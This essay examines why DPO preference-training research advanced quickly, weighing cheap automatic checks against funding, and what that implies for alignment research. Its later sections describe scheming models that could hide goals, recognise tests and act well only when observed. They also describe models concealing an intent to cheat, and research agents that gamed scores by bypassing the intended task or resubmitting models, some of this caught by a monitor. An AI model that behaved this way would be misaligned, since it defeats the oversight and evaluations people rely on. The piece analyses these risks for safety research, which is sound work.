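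The dates again fit poorly with the idea that cheap checking explains the speed. The mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, so researchers had an excellent cheap check for about four years before the surge of 2025. The surge came shortly after the company DeepSeek published the GRPO algorithm in 2024 and demonstrated in January 2025, with its model DeepSeek-R1, that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning. Better free base models probably helped too, by giving GRPO more correct answers to reinforce.

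But automatic checks do explain which tasks researchers chose. They concentrated on mathematics, programming and tool use, where a program can check the results, and worked much less on essay writing or advice. A demonstration by a rich company can start a rush of research, but researchers then favor tasks they can already test.

The cost of reinforcement learning experiments varied widely. One run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model cost about $8 in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, while the extension of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning cost about $226,000. A small group could afford to study the method on small models, but only a well-funded one could study it on the most capable open models.

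### How much compute earlier inventions needed

DPO is only one case. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers a broader sample from pretraining. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether limits on computing would slow the invention of better algorithms. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the computing used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

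About half of these ideas would have been possible for a researcher limited to the computing that trained GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100 processors. The experiments behind the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Those behind byte-pair encoding, a standard way of dividing text into tokens, took 9 × 10¹⁸. SFT and DPO on Pythia 2.8B together take roughly 8 × 10¹⁸, assuming that the processors run at 40% of their peak speed. Meng and colleagues trained every SimPO model on eight H100s, the same number as in Barnett's hypothetical limit. DPO therefore looks like many other successful ideas in machine learning in how little computing it needs.

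But Barnett's appendix also attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to industry and only seven to universities. Industry led even among the 14 innovations whose reported hardware amounted to about eight H100s or less, producing nine to universities' five. It evidently had advantages other than computing power, perhaps including staff, software and the chance to see which problems matter in very large training runs.

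These numbers have limitations. Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Developers tend to cite their own colleagues, so starting from models built by companies probably inflates industry's share. He notes that DeepSeek itself made five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3. He also excludes post-training and suggests that post-training experiments may need less computing.

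Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computing, the amount used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The hardware involved grew about 2.1-fold a year, while the computing that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will involve hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, so the low cost of inventing in 2023 may not last.

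For years, pretraining researchers have been able to check their work very cheaply by measuring how accurately a model predicts the next token in held-out text. If cheap checking were enough for small groups to lead, universities should have made more than seven of these 36 innovations, even allowing for Barnett's bias towards companies.

### Why the conditions work together

This evidence supports a strong case that money explains the speed. Attention to DPO took off when companies and a well-connected university group released better inputs. Researchers avoided PPO when it was expensive, even though the checks could have favoured it. DPO itself grew out of RLHF, which OpenAI had paid to develop. More generally, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments to test their ideas. *The Compute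 Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that industry-only teams trained about 81% of large-scale models in 2022, and attributes this to academics' limited funds for hardware.

The best reply is that several companies had money on this scale, yet the method that changed open post-training came from six people at Stanford. A company may have found something similar and not published it, but outsiders can't know. The 81% also includes large models, which academics did not need to train to invent a loss function. Upstream spending made the work possible, but it did not determine who would do it or what they would find.

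The argument that cheap checking explains the speed depends on how many complete experiments a group can afford. Suppose a DPO run costs $100, which is in the range for Zephyr, and a PPO run costs $1,400, based on the ratio of machine-hours in Tülu 3. Evaluating each trained model's answers costs $10 with a judge model or about $240 with crowd-workers. The table shows how many complete experiments a group could afford with $10,000.

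| | Checked by a judge model | Checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90 | 29 |
| PPO | 7 | 6 |

Cheap checks triple the number of DPO experiments a group can run on the same budget. Without them, checking would cost more than twice as much as training, and many groups could not afford a sweep over a few dozen settings. This large effect supports the view that judge models mattered a great deal to this field.

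The second row shows the limit of that view. With PPO, cheap checking adds only one experiment, because nearly all the money goes on training. Cheap runs have a large effect in either column, but a much larger one when checking is also cheap. Each saving makes the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to credit the 90 experiments to just one of them.

These prices exclude inputs that groups get for free, such as the base model. A group that first had to spend around $3 million on a base model like Llama 3 8B could run no experiments on this budget. The table also doesn't show whether the checks were accurate. If a model biased toward long answers judges ninety experiments, the group may learn mainly how to produce long answers, which is one reason so many methods brought so little improvement.

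The claim that checking rather than money explains the speed holds up reasonably well if "money" means the budgets of the groups that invented these methods. Google DeepMind had far more money than the universities, yet its contribution to the wave was a theory paper. The claim fails if "money" includes what others spent on base models, on GPT-4 and on the labels GPT-4 produced, because without that spending there would have been nothing to train and no cheap judge. GPT-4's role is a particular problem for the fifth premise, because industrial money paid for the cheap check.

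## What the case can show about alignment research

The DPO case is limited evidence that slow progress on other alignment problems is due more to weak checks than to lack of money. The argument is that university groups with little money made fast progress on preference training because its results were cheap to check. That premise is doubtful, since new methods appeared much faster than better models did, and companies paid for most of the inputs. Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would follow only if preference training is representative of alignment work, judge scores measure alignment, and one success is a guide to other problems.

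### Two meanings of alignment

In his 2024 lecture, Lambert defined alignment as training a model to mirror what users want, with any loss function. DPO is alignment work by that definition.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses a different property: whether an AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming model could give answers that people like on every prompt they check.

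The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers in the dataset, so it can't detect how a model behaves in situations the dataset doesn't cover. Two models could give identical probabilities to every answer in UltraFeedback, even if one of them would copy private files to an outside server when its actions appeared not to be logged. They would have the same loss and implicit rewards on that dataset, and probably similar win rates on ordinary chat prompts. Adding more preference pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

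Preference training can still help with alignment in this stricter sense if the pairs show the right behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to make models less inclined to seek power. Preference optimization, mostly DPO, was the basis of 95% of the methods the agents proposed. So the university groups were working on a tool that alignment researchers use. But a higher win rate doesn't show that a model has become more trustworthy, and sometimes win rate rises while trustworthiness falls, as when DPO made Olmo 3 7B more sycophantic.

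### What a judge's score stands in for

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they mainly check whether a clear quantitative measure improved. In what he calls normal science, researchers have to interpret their results but can test their interpretations with further experiments or check them mathematically. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can do little except think and argue.

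Some alignment research is number-go-up work, such as lowering a model's rate of sycophancy. Some is normal science. One of Carlsmith's examples is the finding that when developers penalize a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it may hide the intention and keep cheating. Other work is largely conceptual, such as deciding whether a whole body of evidence shows that a powerful system is safe. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating the experimental work but much less so about the conceptual work, because people have a poor record of settling conceptual questions.

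Research on DPO variants tries to raise a benchmark score, which makes it the easiest kind of alignment research to evaluate, but even here the score is a proxy. A judge model's choices are a proxy for what people would prefer, and people's preferences are a proxy for whether the model is honest and safe. Judge models have biases that make their choices a less reliable guide to human preferences, and AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard don't test whether the responses people prefer come from a model that is honest and safe.

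Research on scheming has no direct measure. As *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out, developers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone must then judge how strongly a good result on a proxy indicates that a powerful AI won't scheme, and that judgment is hard to check.

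The consequences of a mistake also differ. DPO research moved fast partly because its mistakes were easy to recover from. A researcher who adopts a useless DPO variant loses some GPU time and can try another. Carlsmith notes that a flawed argument for the safety of a dangerous system might not allow a second attempt.

### Generalizing from one success

People discuss DPO because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence that cheap checks speed up alignment research. Suppose ten alignment problems have cheap checks and ten don't, and work moves fast on three in each group. Cheap checks make no difference here, but someone who looked only at the fast-moving problems with cheap checks would find three cases that seemed to confirm their importance.

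A general rule therefore has to account for the unsuccessful cases too, and some of them, such as pretraining, fit it poorly. The history of science offers the rule some support from beyond this one episode in machine learning. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that repeated testing corrects errors well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are hard to verify. But the two fields differ in many other ways, including how complicated their subjects are, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in error correction comes from ease of testing.

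### Ample money and a property that resists testing

A more direct contrast would be a well-funded problem with no good way to check the answer. One candidate is whether a model behaves the same when it believes it is unobserved. Large AI companies have strong reasons to want an answer and can pay for extensive testing. Yet in 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".

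Every test involves observing the model, so a model that behaves well in a test may be trustworthy or may have recognized the test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of an AI research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can also pick up subtler clues, including who wrote a text.

Money can help here by paying for more tests. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model misbehaves whenever it believes it is unobserved, and the model then behaves well in all 1,000 tests they run. If a misbehaving model had a 99% chance of recognizing each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 1,000 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the researchers could practically rule out the problem.

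Now suppose instead that all the tests share one clue, and that a misbehaving model has a 90% chance of knowing it and recognizing every test. After 1,000 passes, the probability that the model is of this kind is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times1}\approx 9.1\%$$

This is hardly lower than the original 10%, and a million more tests with the same clue would not change it. Spending more on tests helps only if their flaws are at least partly independent. Researchers at the AI Security Institute worry about something similar in bodies of research. Ten papers may each provide evidence that a model is safe, but if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, they can all be wrong.

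The contrast supports the view that money can't simply replace a good check, but it doesn't show that money is unimportant. A company could pay people to find the shared clue and build more realistic tests, or to study the model's internal workings. Carlsmith thinks a very large amount of such work could help a lot. Progress may also be slow because the problem is intrinsically hard, whatever the checks or the budget. Nobody can say with much confidence how slow it is, because there is no good measure of the property.

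### Automated research on measurable failures

Some recent experiments approach the question from the other side, by choosing alignment problems that do have a measure. In the first, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. It is a small-scale version of humans supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

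$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

If the weak teacher is 60% accurate and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels, a student with 70% accuracy has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

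The result held only partly in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but another of the top methods made programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Some agents also avoided solving the intended problem. One ignored the teacher and used the most common answer to each mathematics question, because that answer was usually right.

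Other work has targeted undesirable behaviour directly. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). A broader study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, without seeing the test questions. An agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A monitoring model rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

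Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored each method on a benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it makes no progress on the third, its geometric mean is zero. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following.

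For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never been told about. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. These are much better checks than the single win rate in many papers on DPO variants.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after about six hours on average. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

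The search was cheap. At the reported $4 an hour for each agent, the model calls used for one failure cost at most $960, less than eight hours of a human researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour. But as with DPO, this figure excludes the cost of developing the model that did the work.

When the agents optimized for a single benchmark instead of several, the result did not generalize. The same kind of well-resourced system produced worse research when its check was weaker. This is closer to a controlled test of the importance of checking than anything in the history of DPO, though it covers only one narrow type of research.

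The study can't show how fast work would go on problems without benchmarks, such as failures that are new or very rare. Its title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out an important qualification in the paper's title, "well-characterized". The researchers also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but it might have missed agents that tried harder to hide their cheating.

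### Checks, staff and access

The strongest argument that checking is the main constraint is that these agents can try hundreds of ideas on a problem for little money once there is a good way to score the results. Anthropic concluded from the first study that the core bottleneck in alignment research could move from thinking of ideas to evaluating them. The AI Security Institute researchers argue that more automated research could even be harmful without better evaluation, because it could produce convincing safety assessments with errors that nobody notices.

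There is also good evidence that resources are a constraint. Wen and colleagues say that human researchers are the current bottleneck, and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work for training automated researchers and few experts to give them feedback. In 2024, Lambert wanted more data and structured access to closed models for his benchmark of reward models.

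Researchers may need a company's cooperation to study a question at all. In a further experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the Sonnet agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The comparison favors the agent, because it optimized for the same ten failures that the test measured. But no university could have run the experiment without Anthropic's cooperation, however good its benchmarks were.

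The two constraints overlap because checks can require a lot of computing. In 48 hours, one processor can run 96 half-hour experiments, but it can't finish one that takes three days. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect some serious failures to appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so finding them reliably could take many long runs. A group with little computing would then be short of both money and good checks. More processors would help with this, but they would do little about a clue shared by every test.

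Some research on better ways to check models' work may suit small groups. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. String theorists already know the answers, so they can tell whether the supervision method worked. He also notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing than experiments to make models more capable. A university group could try this with problems its own experts can grade, though a method that works on physics might still fail on a model that is trying to deceive its supervisors.
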